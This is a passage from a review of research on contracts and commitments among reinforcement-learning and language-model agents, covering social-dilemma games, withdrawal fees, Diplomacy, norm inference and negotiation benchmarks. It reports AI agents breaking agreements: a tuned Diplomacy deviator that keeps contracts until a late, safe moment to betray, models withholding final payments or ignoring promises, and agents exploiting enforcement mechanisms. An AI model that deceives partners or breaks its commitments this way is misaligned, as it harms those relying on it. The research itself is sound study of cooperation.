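| Prisoner's Dilemma, no contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
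| Prisoner's Dilemma, unenforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, enforced | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag Hunt, no contract | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
| Stag Hunt, unenforced | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag Hunt, enforced | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

The agents given no instruction provide the best evidence on whether agents keep agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unenforced agreement raised their success rate from 9% to 89% without changing anyone's reward. They even put in high effort, which the agreement could not mention, much as the human worker walks around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it.

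A sample prompt in the paper's appendix includes an instruction to honour the commitment and follow the agreed terms. The models may have been following that instruction, which is a simpler explanation for their behaviour than a disposition to comply. They might have behaved differently if they had seen only the text of the agreement.

### A contract for a shared lake

In the fishing game, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish they leave double by the next month, up to that limit, so the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 600 tons in the game's 12 months. In a less predictable version, the remaining fish multiply by either 1.5 or 2.5. Each month the agents can vote on a new agreement, and under enforced contracts a program applies it to their catches.

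Compared with no contract, enforced contracts lowered the total catch by about 28 tons in the predictable version and made no clear difference in the other version. Unenforced agreements raised the catch by 30 to 32 tons. Huang and colleagues explain that agents with enforced contracts set limits far below what the lake could sustain and then left them in place. In rounds where an enforced contract was provably inefficient, the agents renegotiated it only 12.2% of the time.

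One group agreed in writing to take 6 tons each from a stock of 70, and to increase this to 10 as the lake recovered. But the program gave each agent 6 tons every month, with no increase. Unless the agents replaced the program, they would go on taking 30 tons a month from a lake that could supply 50.

Selfish agents also tried to over-harvest in 28.2% of rounds under enforced contracts, compared with 38.7% under unenforced ones. The program, not the agents' restraint, kept many catches within the limit by cutting any excess. Because of this, agents often weren't penalized for asking for too much, so their attempts don't show that they would have accepted a penalty to overfish.

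Unpredictable growth is a weaker test of the theorem than hidden effort, because the contract's program could read the current stock. A fixed catch of 50 tons a month would empty a full lake in the third month if growth was slow in the first two, but the agents could have agreed to catch less whenever the stock fell.

### Do agents also have to care about one another?

Huang and colleagues conclude that developers must build agents that care about others' welfare, because designing contracts and other rules is not enough. In the fishing game, changing all five agents from selfish to prosocial raised the total catch by about 120 tons, averaged over the kinds of contract. This effect was much larger than any contract's.

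In their model, a prosocial agent maximises its own reward plus λ times the group's total reward. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises an agent's own reward by 1 and lowers the total by 1, so the agent cooperates if λ is above 1. When λ is 1, the agent gives its own reward twice the weight of the other's. The reward-sharing contract has the same threshold, since agents cooperate under it if they keep less than two thirds of their rewards. Making an agent care about others is also a change of reward, but the designer makes it inside the agent instead of through a contract.

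Huang and colleagues made this change with a prompt. In the fishing game, they told prosocial agents that their reward was the whole group's catch. The results show that language models can follow such an instruction and that the group benefits when they all do. They don't show that an agent trained to care about others would still do so if its owner told it to put the owner first. Huang and colleagues leave training to future work.

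They do offer some evidence that models are not prosocial by default. They estimated λ from games without contracts, and it was near zero for four of the five models and at least 4.1 for the other, GPT-4o. But those four models still did well after an agreement when they were not told to be selfish, so a low λ did not prevent cooperation.

Prosocial agents have weaknesses of their own. Huang and colleagues note that a single selfish agent can cause a collapse, so an owner would want some assurance about the other agents before deploying a prosocial one. Prosocial agents also have to know which action is best for the group, and even then they may fail to coordinate. In the Stag Hunt of Wang and colleagues, two agents that both forage get a total of 2. If one switches to hunting alone, the total falls, so two fully prosocial agents could both continue to forage. (The definition of a social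 dilemma in Huang and colleagues excludes this game, because it requires every switch to cooperation to raise welfare.)

Caring about welfare is also different from keeping an agreement. Suppose five agents agree to take 3 tons each from a full lake, and four of them do. The fifth could take 38 tons and the lake would still be full the next month. A fully prosocial agent would take the 38 tons, because that raises the total catch. An agent that keeps its agreements would take 3 tons and propose a higher limit.

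## Agreements that can be broken, and what keeps them

Agents cannot breach a transfer contract, but they can breach some other agreements, so they need a reason to keep those. Researchers have tried a fee for leaving the agreement, retaliation by the agents who were let down, and a penalty that an agent itself assigns to breaking a rule.

### Paying to leave

In Smith's contract net, a processor that had assigned a task could cancel it with a message, even if another processor had already done part of the work. This did no harm because all the processors were working on the same problem, but an agent that pursues its own reward would want compensation. Sandholm and Lesser provided for this with levelled-commitment contracts, which they presented in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (1996) and *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001). The parties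 agree on the work, its price and a withdrawal fee for each of them. Either party can end the contract at any time by paying its fee to the other. An agent breaches the contract only if it neither does its part nor pays the fee.

Suppose that the eater from the earlier example hires the cleaner for 6.5. The cleaning is worth 10 to the eater and costs the cleaner 3, so each gains 3.5. Before starting, the cleaner is offered another job and cannot do both. The two agents together gain 7 if it cleans, so leaving raises the total only if the other job is worth more than 7. The cleaner, however, compares the other job, minus the fee, with its own gain of 3.5:

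| Fee | The cleaner leaves if the other job is worth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 4.5 | It sometimes leaves when it should stay |
| 3.5 | More than 7 | It leaves exactly when this raises the total |
| 6 | More than 9.5 | It sometimes stays when it should leave |

If the fee is 1 and the other job is worth 5, the cleaner leaves and keeps 4 after paying the fee. The eater gets 1 instead of 3.5, and the total falls from 7 to 5. With a fee of 3.5, the eater gets the same amount whether or not the cleaner leaves.

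The agents could instead write a contract that says what to do for each job that might come up. Listing every event is hard, and Sandholm and Lesser point out that an agent may also lie about an event that only it can see. With a fee, the cleaner decides for itself whether to break the agreement and pays if it does, so nobody has to check whether the other job exists.

The right fee is harder to find when the other side's loss is also uncertain. In Sandholm and Lesser's main example, a buyer needs a task done and a seller can do it, but each will later get an offer from someone else. The buyer's alternative will cost between 0 and 100, and the seller's will pay between 0 and 110, with all values equally likely. By waiting, the buyer expects to pay 50 and the seller expects to earn 55, so no binding price suits both. A price of 52.5 suits both if the buyer can leave by paying 30 and the seller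 by paying 20. The buyer's expected cost then falls to about 45.8, and the seller's expected income rises to about 61.7.

If the buyer's fee is so high that the buyer never leaves, the seller's fee has to be between 2.5 and about 34. If the seller had no fee, it would leave slightly more than half the time. The buyer would pay 52.5 when the seller stayed and 50 on average when the seller left, which is worse than having no contract. If the seller's fee were above about 34, the seller would do better to wait for its other offer.

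Even when fees benefit both parties on average, they can lead to inefficient decisions. With fees of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller, a seller with an outside offer of 90 gains 17.5 by leaving. If the buyer's alternative turns out to cost 95, the buyer loses 22.5, so the pair is worse off by 5. Agents can also be too reluctant to leave. A seller with an offer of 80 would get 60 by leaving and 52.5 under the contract, but it stays because there is a 22.5% chance that the buyer will leave, which would give the seller both the 80 and the fee of 30. This makes staying worth about 65.4 on average. Sandholm and Lesser prove that, even when agents wait for each other to leave, the best contract with fees is never worse for the pair than the best binding one, provided that the outside offers have known limits. This is because very high fees make a contract binding.

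Mitsubishi used these contracts in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan. Someone still has to make agents pay the fee in such a market. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) points out that an agent can dispute a penalty that is not based on a legal theory, and that the system needs a way to work out compensation for events the penalty clauses do not cover.

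### Penalties that are too high

A penalty can also discourage agents from promising anything. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, trained four identical agents, each representing a country, to make agreements that they could break. In each of 70 simulated years, every agent offered each of the others a level of effort on methane and requested one in return. The agents accepted or rejected these offers and then chose what to do. An agent that fell short of its highest accepted commitment lost a fixed amount of reward, which nobody received. The ranges below cover three training runs at each level of penalty:

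| Penalty | Total reward before penalties | Commitments broken | Average effort promised, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | Not given | Not given |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 5 to 15 of 69 | 0.11 to 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | None | 0.19 to 0.83 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | None | 0.00 to 0.32 |

For comparison, a fixed policy of equal effort by all four agents yielded −87.12. Agents with no penalty did worse because each gained by leaving the effort to the others. Agents with a low or medium penalty did better.

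The size of the penalty should matter only if agents sometimes break their commitments, as with the fine in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These agents probably broke many by accident early in training. A high penalty would then have taught them not to promise much, as happened to the untrained agents of Hughes, Anthony and colleagues with breakable contracts. Although the agents promised less under the high penalty, warming still peaked at about 1.47 °C, as it did under the medium penalty, compared with about 1.55 °C with none, so the agents cut emissions without promising to.

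### Punishing breach in Diplomacy

When nobody outside the game collects fees or imposes penalties, the agents have to respond to a breach themselves. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. One player's army can support another's attack, so players gain by coordinating. They negotiate before each turn and then all move at once, and the rules do not require them to do what they said they would.

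Kramár and colleagues started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. They froze the neural network that estimated each player's chance of winning from any position, and added a way to negotiate. Each contract covers two agents and restricts their moves on the next turn, without transferring any reward. Zhu and colleagues see an advantage in such contracts because changing agents' incentives may not be feasible in practice.

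There are two negotiation protocols:

- **Mutual Proposal.** The only available contract is a peace, under which neither agent may attack the other or help anyone else to do so. It takes effect if both agents propose it.
- **Propose-Choose.** Each agent can propose one detailed plan to every other agent, specifying all the moves that both will make. Each then chooses one plan from those it has proposed or received. Two agents have a deal if they choose the same plan.

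Under Mutual Proposal, an agent simulates the next turn many times with and without a peace agreement, and proposes peace if the agreement raises its own estimated chance of winning. Under Propose-Choose, the agent can't check every plan because a turn can have more than 10²¹ legal actions. It samples promising moves for both sides, combines them into plans, and uses the Nash bargaining solution to pick one that its partner is also likely to choose. Each side's outside option includes signing with someone else, so the agent must also simulate the other negotiations.

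When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not under Propose-Choose, and up to 56% more often under Mutual Proposal. The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. The more sophisticated kind, the Conditional Deviator, assumes that its partner will keep the contract and looks for its own best move, whether or not the contract allows it. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

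Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. One was to refuse all further deals with an agent that had broken one, which greatly reduced the advantage of breach. The other, stronger defence was to retaliate. After a breach by agent j, a Sanctioning Agent i stops maximising its own chance of winning, Vᵢ, and instead maximises

Vᵢ − αVⱼ, with α = 1

Suppose one move would give the agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator a 30% chance, while another would give the agent 18% and the deviator 20%. The agent scores each move by subtracting the deviator's chance from its own, which gives −10 for the first and −2 for the second. It therefore chooses the second move, which lowers its own chance by 2 percentage points and the deviator's by 10. Sanctioning Agents won much more often than Conditional Deviators when most players were Sanctioning Agents.

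A Conditional Deviator is an easy opponent because it breaks contracts for even a tiny gain, which turns other agents against it early. The researchers therefore tuned a Learned Deviator to play against six Sanctioning Agents. It keeps its contracts until breaking one brings a large enough immediate gain and the other agents are too weak or poorly placed to do it much harm in return. It won only 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose. If every game had one winner, a 1.7% advantage would mean that the Learned Deviator won about 14.5% of games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.3%.

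The Learned Deviator honoured 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. In games where it broke one, it did so on average on turn 82 of 101 and turn 93 of 110, respectively, and it won slightly more than half of these games. It therefore had no fixed tendency to keep its contracts, and its first 80 turns would have given little warning of a breach. The tuning covered only two thresholds, one for the gain from breaking a contract and one for the danger of retaliation. A deviator that planned around particular opponents might have gained more.

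Retaliation also disadvantages the agent that carries it out. The Sanctioning Agents retaliate because the researchers built this into their objective, not because it helps them win. An agent free to learn might stop retaliating, and its threat would then no longer be credible. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, because its members can gain by ceasing to punish or by breaking contracts. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or reputations that carry over from one game to the next, could make cooperation more stable.

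Agents can also abuse a system of punishment. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage over competitors, without being trained or prompted to do so. More robust designs estimated each agent's reliability over time and penalised repeated misbehaviour more heavily.

### Rules that agents infer from one another

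An agent may also keep to a rule because breaking it would leave it worse off. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that work out a group's rules by watching how its members behave. These agents never propose, accept or negotiate anything, so Wyse and colleagues are mistaken when they cite this work, alongside that of Haupt and colleagues, as an example of agents bargaining over the parameter of a fixed contract.

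Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call their model a norm-augmented Markov game. It adds to an ordinary Markov game a set of possible rules and each agent's beliefs about which of them the group follows. The rules take two forms:

- A **prohibition** consists of a set of actions and a result that they must not bring about. For example, an agent must not move onto a square if that square holds apples and lies in someone else's territory.
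- An **obligation** consists of a trigger, a goal and a time limit. A cleaner that finds the river more than 30% polluted has to clean it within 20 steps. A farmer has to pay its cleaner in apples within 30 steps.

Each agent subtracts an expected cost for violations from its ordinary reward R:

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) · C(ν) · ν(h)

The sum runs over all possible rules ν. P(ν) is the agent's belief that the rule is in force, C(ν) is the penalty the agent attaches to breaking it, and ν(h) is 1 if the agent's behaviour has broken the rule and 0 otherwise. If an apple is worth 1 and the penalty is 2, the agent leaves a forbidden apple alone once it is more than 50% sure that the rule is in force. Like a transfer contract, this changes the agent's reward, but the change happens inside the agent, and no other agent receives what the violator loses. Every action stays available, so an agent can still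 break a rule if it expects to gain more than the penalty.

Working out this sum for every possible set of rules would take too long, so the agents simplify. In some experiments, they follow every rule they are at least 95% sure of and ignore the rest. In others, they draw a set of rules at random according to their beliefs, follow it for 10 or 15 steps, and draw again.

The agents plan in two modes. Normally they collect apples while taking into account the penalty for breaking prohibitions. When something triggers an obligation, they switch to pursuing its goal, which earns a reward of 1, and apples earn nothing. A farmer on its way to pay a cleaner therefore doesn't consider whether it would gain more by keeping the apples, though it would if the contract merely fined it for not paying. The farmer can still violate the obligation by arriving too late.

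To learn the rules, an agent assumes that everyone else knows them and mostly complies. It starts by giving each possible rule a 5% probability, which it updates by Bayes' theorem. Suppose that passing up a nearby apple is three times as likely if a rule forbids taking it. The odds of the rule start at 1 to 19 and triple with every such observation, so after six observations the agent is about 97% sure that the rule exists.

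### How well the agents learned the rules

In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five of 68 possible rules. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that earlier methods without planning needed millions. By the end, it had found 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real, which works out to about four real rules and nine imaginary ones. For example, because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, the newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was very dirty, and concluded that moving was forbidden then.

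The newcomer had the most trouble with the rule about paying the cleaner, which is the closest of the five to a transfer contract. After 300 steps, its belief in this rule was only about 40%. Farmers had to run after their cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that there was no such rule. An explicit contract would avoid this problem, because agents would know what they owe even if they had never seen anyone pay.

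Groups that followed the rules collected more reward in total and exhausted fewer apple fields than groups without them. Most of the benefit seemed to come from the cleaning obligations. The prohibitions on picking sparse apples had little effect, perhaps because the apples saved for later were offset by those that agents had to forgo immediately.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also replaced agents one by one with newcomers to test whether the rules would survive. A prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when they lived for 600. Each obligation applied to only one role, so newcomers had few examples to learn from. Randomly redrawing the rules probably made this worse, because an agent could abandon an obligation halfway through, giving others less evidence that it existed.

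Three agents that started with no established rules developed shared ones without punishment. Many of these rules were useless, such as one against moving while facing east. Because agents are averse to breaking any rule they believe in, a rule can persist even if it helps no one.

All of this depends on agents that care about following rules. An agent with a violation cost of zero could take whatever it liked without punishment. The other agents would also treat its violations as evidence against the rule, so one persistent violator could weaken their compliance. The researchers note that sanctions could be added to the model when a designer does not control every agent's motivation.

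### Observation, cost and the last encounter

The three approaches need different information and put the cost of enforcement on different agents:

| | Withdrawal fees | Retaliation in Diplomacy | Inferred rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What has to be observed** | Whether each agent did its part or paid its fee | Whether a partner's move fits the contract | How others behave over many steps |
| **Who bears the cost** | The agent that leaves, and whoever collects the fee | The agent that retaliates, and the deviator | The agent that follows the rule |
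| **In a last encounter** | Works if someone can still collect the fee | Fails | Works if the agent already knows the rule |

Retaliation does not deter breaches in a last encounter because its harm comes on later turns. Suppose that breaking a deal immediately raises an agent's chance of winning by 3 percentage points, and that retaliation lowers it by half a point on each later turn. The agent then gains from breaking the deal whenever fewer than six turns remain. If self-interested agents know which turn is the last, the problem can spread backwards through the whole game, because no agent expects deals to hold at the end, whatever happened before. The Sanctioning Agents avoid this only because they always keep their own contracts and always retaliate, whether or not doing so helps them win.

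Retaliation has no effect if two agents meet only once. A fee can still work between strangers, for example if both leave a deposit with a third party that can tell whether they did their part. Rule-following can work too, but not if the agent has to learn the rules from the strangers. An agent that initially gives every rule a 5% probability will ignore nearly all of them at first, and a single encounter may end before it has seen enough behaviour to correct this.

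Another option for a single encounter is to prevent breach. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require an agent to supply a machine-checkable proof before any operation it requests can run. The proof must show that the operation respects the agreed constraints in every case that the agent's model allows. They prove that the constraints then hold throughout execution, even if the agent is adversarial, so the other party doesn't need to trust the agent or expect to deal with it again. Such a check can stop an agent from doing something it promised not to do, but it is less clear how it could make an idle agent clean the river.

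## Language-model agents that negotiate their own terms

A reinforcement learner can propose only the contracts that its designer built an action for, which usually means picking a number. Agents built on language models can also write the terms. The eater and the cleaner could agree on 6.5 per cleaning, nothing in weeks when rain has already cleared the river, and double for a cleaning at short notice, even if no designer had thought about rain or short notice.

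Language-model agents can reason about a contract before acting under it, so they don't need thousands of episodes to find a useful one. But they lack trained value estimates, so they have to predict a contract's effects from its text. The text doesn't change any agent's reward by itself. Either a program or a judge has to apply it, or the agents have to choose to comply.

### Haggling over emeralds

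Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) were the first to have language-model agents negotiate their own contracts, in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*. They adapted Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by prompting a language model for its actions. Two agents negotiate the terms in ordinary English and then play. During play, a judge applies the contract and gives the agents feedback, which they use to adjust their behaviour.

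In one game, agents called Gizmo and Glitch can mine iron and diamonds. A piece of iron is worth 4 emeralds to Gizmo, and a diamond is worth 5 to Glitch. Without a contract, each mined selfishly and the total was lower than it could have been. In the published negotiation, Gizmo proposed to mine all 12 pieces of iron, leave all 6 diamonds to Glitch, and pay Glitch 10 emeralds at the end. Glitch accepted this division of the work, so they haggled only over the payment:

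| Payment | Proposed by | Gizmo's total | Glitch's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gizmo | 38 | 40 |
| 14 | Glitch | 34 | 44 |
| 9 | Gizmo | 39 | 39 |
| 11 | Glitch | 37 | 41 |

Glitch turned down 10 emeralds because of an arithmetic mistake. It added them to its own total but did not subtract them from Gizmo's, so it calculated that Gizmo would end up with 48. It asked for 14, which by its count would make their totals equal. Gizmo correctly calculated that 9 would. Glitch agreed that 9 seemed fair, then asked for 11 because diamonds take more effort to mine. Gizmo accepted, paying more than it had first offered.

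The agents ended up bargaining over a number, much as in a fixed-form contract, but they had chosen the form themselves. Unlike the agents in bargaining theory, they compared their final totals and never mentioned their outside options.

A second game was a version of Cleanup in which giant mushrooms regrow only while the river contains fewer than seven blocks of slime. The agents did best under a contract that gave each a permanent job. A contract that made them regularly swap jobs produced less, because switching took time, but more than having no contract. Yocum and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary, as does Yocum (2024) in a thesis with the same title. The published results include only two contracts for each game, so they show that agents can write useful contracts but not how reliably they do so.

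### Proposing payments and voting on them

Tewolde and colleagues provide much more data, from simpler games. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Trust Game, and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other.

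Every player first drafts a contract that attaches payments to actions. Each player then votes for as many drafts as it likes, and the draft with the most votes wins. Finally, each player accepts or rejects the winning contract and plays the game once. If all accept, the payments happen automatically, so these are transfer contracts in which the agents choose which actions to reward or penalise.

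The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each one to maximise its own points, and had every combination of models play three times. They compared contracts with several alternatives. One was a mediator, which plays on behalf of everyone who delegates to it, following a plan that the players also draft and vote on. The others were repeated play with the same partner, and play with changing partners whose records are visible. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates:

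| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not measured |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually replace lower-scoring ones. This selection removes the few cooperators when there is no arrangement, but when contracts are available it removes the models that handle them badly.

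Scores under contracts varied widely around the average of 0.80. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. A score above 1 is possible because payments can move reward from one player to another. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes too nice to players that defected. Its score rose to 0.80 after selection had reduced the number of those players.

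In the public goods game, 94% of the drafts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did, and 81% did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, which was harder, 83% of Claude's drafts succeeded, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

The payoffs may explain this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any fine above 1 works, as before. In the Trust Game, each player gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares, but the second can get 20 by keeping everything, so the fine has to exceed 10. A fine of 11 on the second player makes cooperation an equilibrium, but investing still isn't always the first player's best choice. If the second player keeps everything and pays the fine, the first player gets 11 by investing and 15 by not investing. To close this gap, the contract also has to fine the first player at least 4 for not investing.

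A group needs only one good draft, and a weak model can vote for a contract it could not have written. In most of the games, at least one draft won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B accepted good contracts more consistently than they delegated to good mediators, which accounts for the gap between contracts and mediators in the table. But contracts can confuse weaker models. In the Stag Hunt, added as a check, contracts were the only arrangement that failed to get these two models to cooperate.

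Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts can support any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. They acknowledge that it also remains an equilibrium for all players to reject contracts and defect, a gap the welfare theorem shares. Their players nearly always avoided this equilibrium.

These conditions are favourable for contracts because each game lasts one round, the players see every payoff, and a player who pays loses only the points transferred. In the simulated financial system of *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, an agent that pays compensation uses up funds it may need later.

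### The same promise in code and in words

Wyse and colleagues tested whether it matters how agents record their agreements. In their benchmark, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of 16 squares, using up a chip of a square's colour each time they enter one. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green ones. A player that reaches the far corner earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and otherwise it gets nothing.

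Without a contract, the players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but either can refuse when the time comes. In the other conditions, they had up to eight turns before the game to negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- **Code.** The players agree on which squares each will pay for. A judge, itself a language model, turns this into a table of squares, payers and colours. Once both players have confirmed the table, a program moves the chips.
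- **Natural language.** The players negotiate over the same thing, but the conversation itself serves as the contract. The judge rereads it at every move and decides whether it covers that move. If it does, the chip moves automatically.
- **Points.** Each player promises the other between 0 and 20 of its points if it reaches the corner.

GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models each played against a copy of itself, with instructions to be selfish. On mutually dependent boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. Both players finished in 79% of these games with code contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with natural-language contracts, even though these were enforced.

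Natural-language and code contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 per player, so the players usually needed further deals during play. They proposed 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4 with code contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with natural-language contracts. When players declined to trade, they cited the existing contract in their reasoning in 94% of cases under natural language and 74% under code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the conversation made the models rely too heavily on a contract that was not enough to get them across.

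The judge probably did not cause this result. It made only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, each time confusing a square with a nearby one. This check does not cover moves it wrongly refused, but the players made about as many moves under natural-language contracts as under code contracts.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code, because players with a code contract also saw a short summary and had to confirm it, which may have helped them notice what was missing. Showing the same kind of summary to players with natural-language contracts would separate the two effects. Every model except GPT-4.1 also played only one game per board. GPT-4.1's success rate with natural-language contracts shifted by 10 percentage points when it played five games per board.

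Code can leave out part of an agreement, and running it exactly as written does not fix that, a point Ciliberto and colleagues make about their machine-checked contracts. This benchmark hardly tests for the problem because a table of squares is easy to write. In *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis*, Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues (2026) had language models describe existing smart contracts, which are programs that move funds automatically, and then rebuild them from the descriptions. Contracts written in one attempt behaved like the originals on 53.9% of replayed transactions, while a system that first asked questions about what the author wanted reached 72.9%.

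Agents can also misunderstand the game they are negotiating about. In one published negotiation, the blue player insisted that it could finish alone, though neither player could on that board. The red player believed this and added a green chip to its offer. Blue then noticed that the offer left out a red square on its route, and the players corrected the contract before signing. If Blue had missed this, the program would have enforced a contract that left Blue stranded.

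### Unequal terms and unequal results

On asymmetric boards, the red player can finish alone but the blue player cannot. Code contracts raised Blue's average reward by 68% there but made no significant difference to Red's. Only 6% of these games left both players better off than they could have been without interacting. A selfish Red therefore had little reason to sign most of the contracts it accepted.

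Contracts over points let Red demand points in exchange for its help. On 39% of asymmetric boards, only one player was promised any points, and with the Qwen models it was 74%. In one example, Red asked for 20 points for its help, Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18, with Red promising no points in return.

Blue still gets most of the benefit, although this looks very unequal. Crossing the board takes six moves, so a player that uses its own chips for every move has 10 left and scores 70. If Blue needs one red chip and Red provides it for 18 points, Red ends up with 65 + 18 = 83 and Blue with 75 − 18 = 57. Without a deal, Red would get 70 and Blue nothing, so Red gains 13 and Blue 57. The Nash bargaining solution would give each a gain of 35, which requires a payment of 40, but the rules cap payments at 20, so even the most one-sided contract available is too generous to Blue by that standard.

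Contracts over points also don't enforce promises about chips. Across all boards, both players finished 62% of the time with contracts over points, compared with 60% without a contract and 79% with code.

Enforcement mattered most when a model's partner was unreliable. In games without a contract, Qwen3-30B kept only 6 of its 102 promises to GPT-4.1 when it moved first. Qwen3-30B scored 51.5 on average, and GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. With a code contract, Qwen3-30B scored 65.2 and GPT-4.1 scored 48.5, so even Qwen3-30B did better.

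### Contracts as limits on behaviour

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) removes enforcement. In its benchmark, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer negotiate in English over prices, deliveries and payments. They then carry out the contract over 11 weeks, alternating between weeks when the customer pays and weeks when the caterer buys ingredients and delivers. Either can ignore the contract, and nobody imposes a penalty.

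A contract of this kind leaves rewards unchanged, so the researchers define it by the behaviour that it permits. Write τ for everything that happens in a game, and C(τ) for a test that gives 1 if those events satisfy the contract and 0 if they don't. A pair of policies complies if

P(C(τ) = 1) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a small allowance for bad luck, set at 0.05. Several pairs of policies may comply, in which case the contract leaves some choices open. Sometimes nothing that the agents can do will satisfy it, for example if the ingredients never arrive.

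The allowance is necessary because the caterer cannot fully control its deliveries. In the least predictable version, if the caterer orders two units of an ingredient, it receives one or two, and if it orders one, it may receive none. A pizza needs one unit each of mozzarella, basil and tomato, which together cost $6 on average. A caterer with no stock has to order two of each, for $12, to be sure of making one pizza. In one of these versions, the pizza is worth only $12 to the customer. The caterer can keep any leftovers, but some may spoil. With fixed prices and no losses, the same pizza costs $4.

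Sajja and colleagues then define three kinds of agent:

- A **rational complier** chooses the most profitable behaviour that satisfies the contract, on the assumption that the other side will comply too.
- A **rational exploiter** chooses whatever is most profitable against a complier. As a caterer, it takes the payments and delivers nothing.
- A **rational conditional complier** behaves like a complier until it sees the other side break the contract, and then protects itself, which in this game means ceasing to pay or deliver.

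The researchers measure a contract's value by how well two conditional compliers would do under it, because such a pair gets the contract's full benefit.

### How well the agents negotiated

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles in every pairing. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, and 84.9% of their contracts would benefit both sides. The rest would leave at least one side worse off than walking away. In the least predictable version with low-value meals, the average contract would benefit both sides in only three of the nine pairings.

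A simple program that starts with a high demand and gradually lowers it tended to reach better contracts than the language models did, and its advantage grew with uncertainty. The models also passed over offers that were better for them than the ones they eventually accepted.

A contract written in natural language can specify what happens if deliveries fall short. For example, the customer might pay less the following week or accept two pastas in place of a missing pizza. The models rarely included such clauses. When prompted to, they did, but their contracts became hardly more complete or easier to satisfy, which suggests that the models could not work out which clauses mattered.

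### How often they broke their contracts

To test compliance separately, Sajja and colleagues generated 180 contracts and had each model carry them out against a program. When the program was a conditional complier, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. A single violation was enough for a game to count, and the models still complied on 81% to 95% of turns.

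The highest rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer. It typically withheld the final payment, which comes after the last delivery, when the caterer can no longer retaliate. This earned it an average of 366.1, compared with 343.8 for a conditional complier in the same role. The agents could avoid this by setting the final payment to zero, but then the caterer would gain nothing from making the last delivery.

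The caterer was the first to break the contract in 16% to 42% of games. One caterer, played by Claude Opus 5, delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, and then stopped. A withdrawal fee like the one Sandholm and Lesser proposed would have made it consider the customer's loss as well.

These breaches were about as common under contracts that were easy to satisfy, so difficulty doesn't explain them. Sajja and colleagues' preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of caterers'.

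The researchers then changed the prompts to instruct the models not to break a contract first, or to tell them that they would interact repeatedly, which gives an agent a selfish reason to comply. Breach fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. For comparison, the conditional complier failed in 2.8% of games as a caterer, presumably through bad luck.

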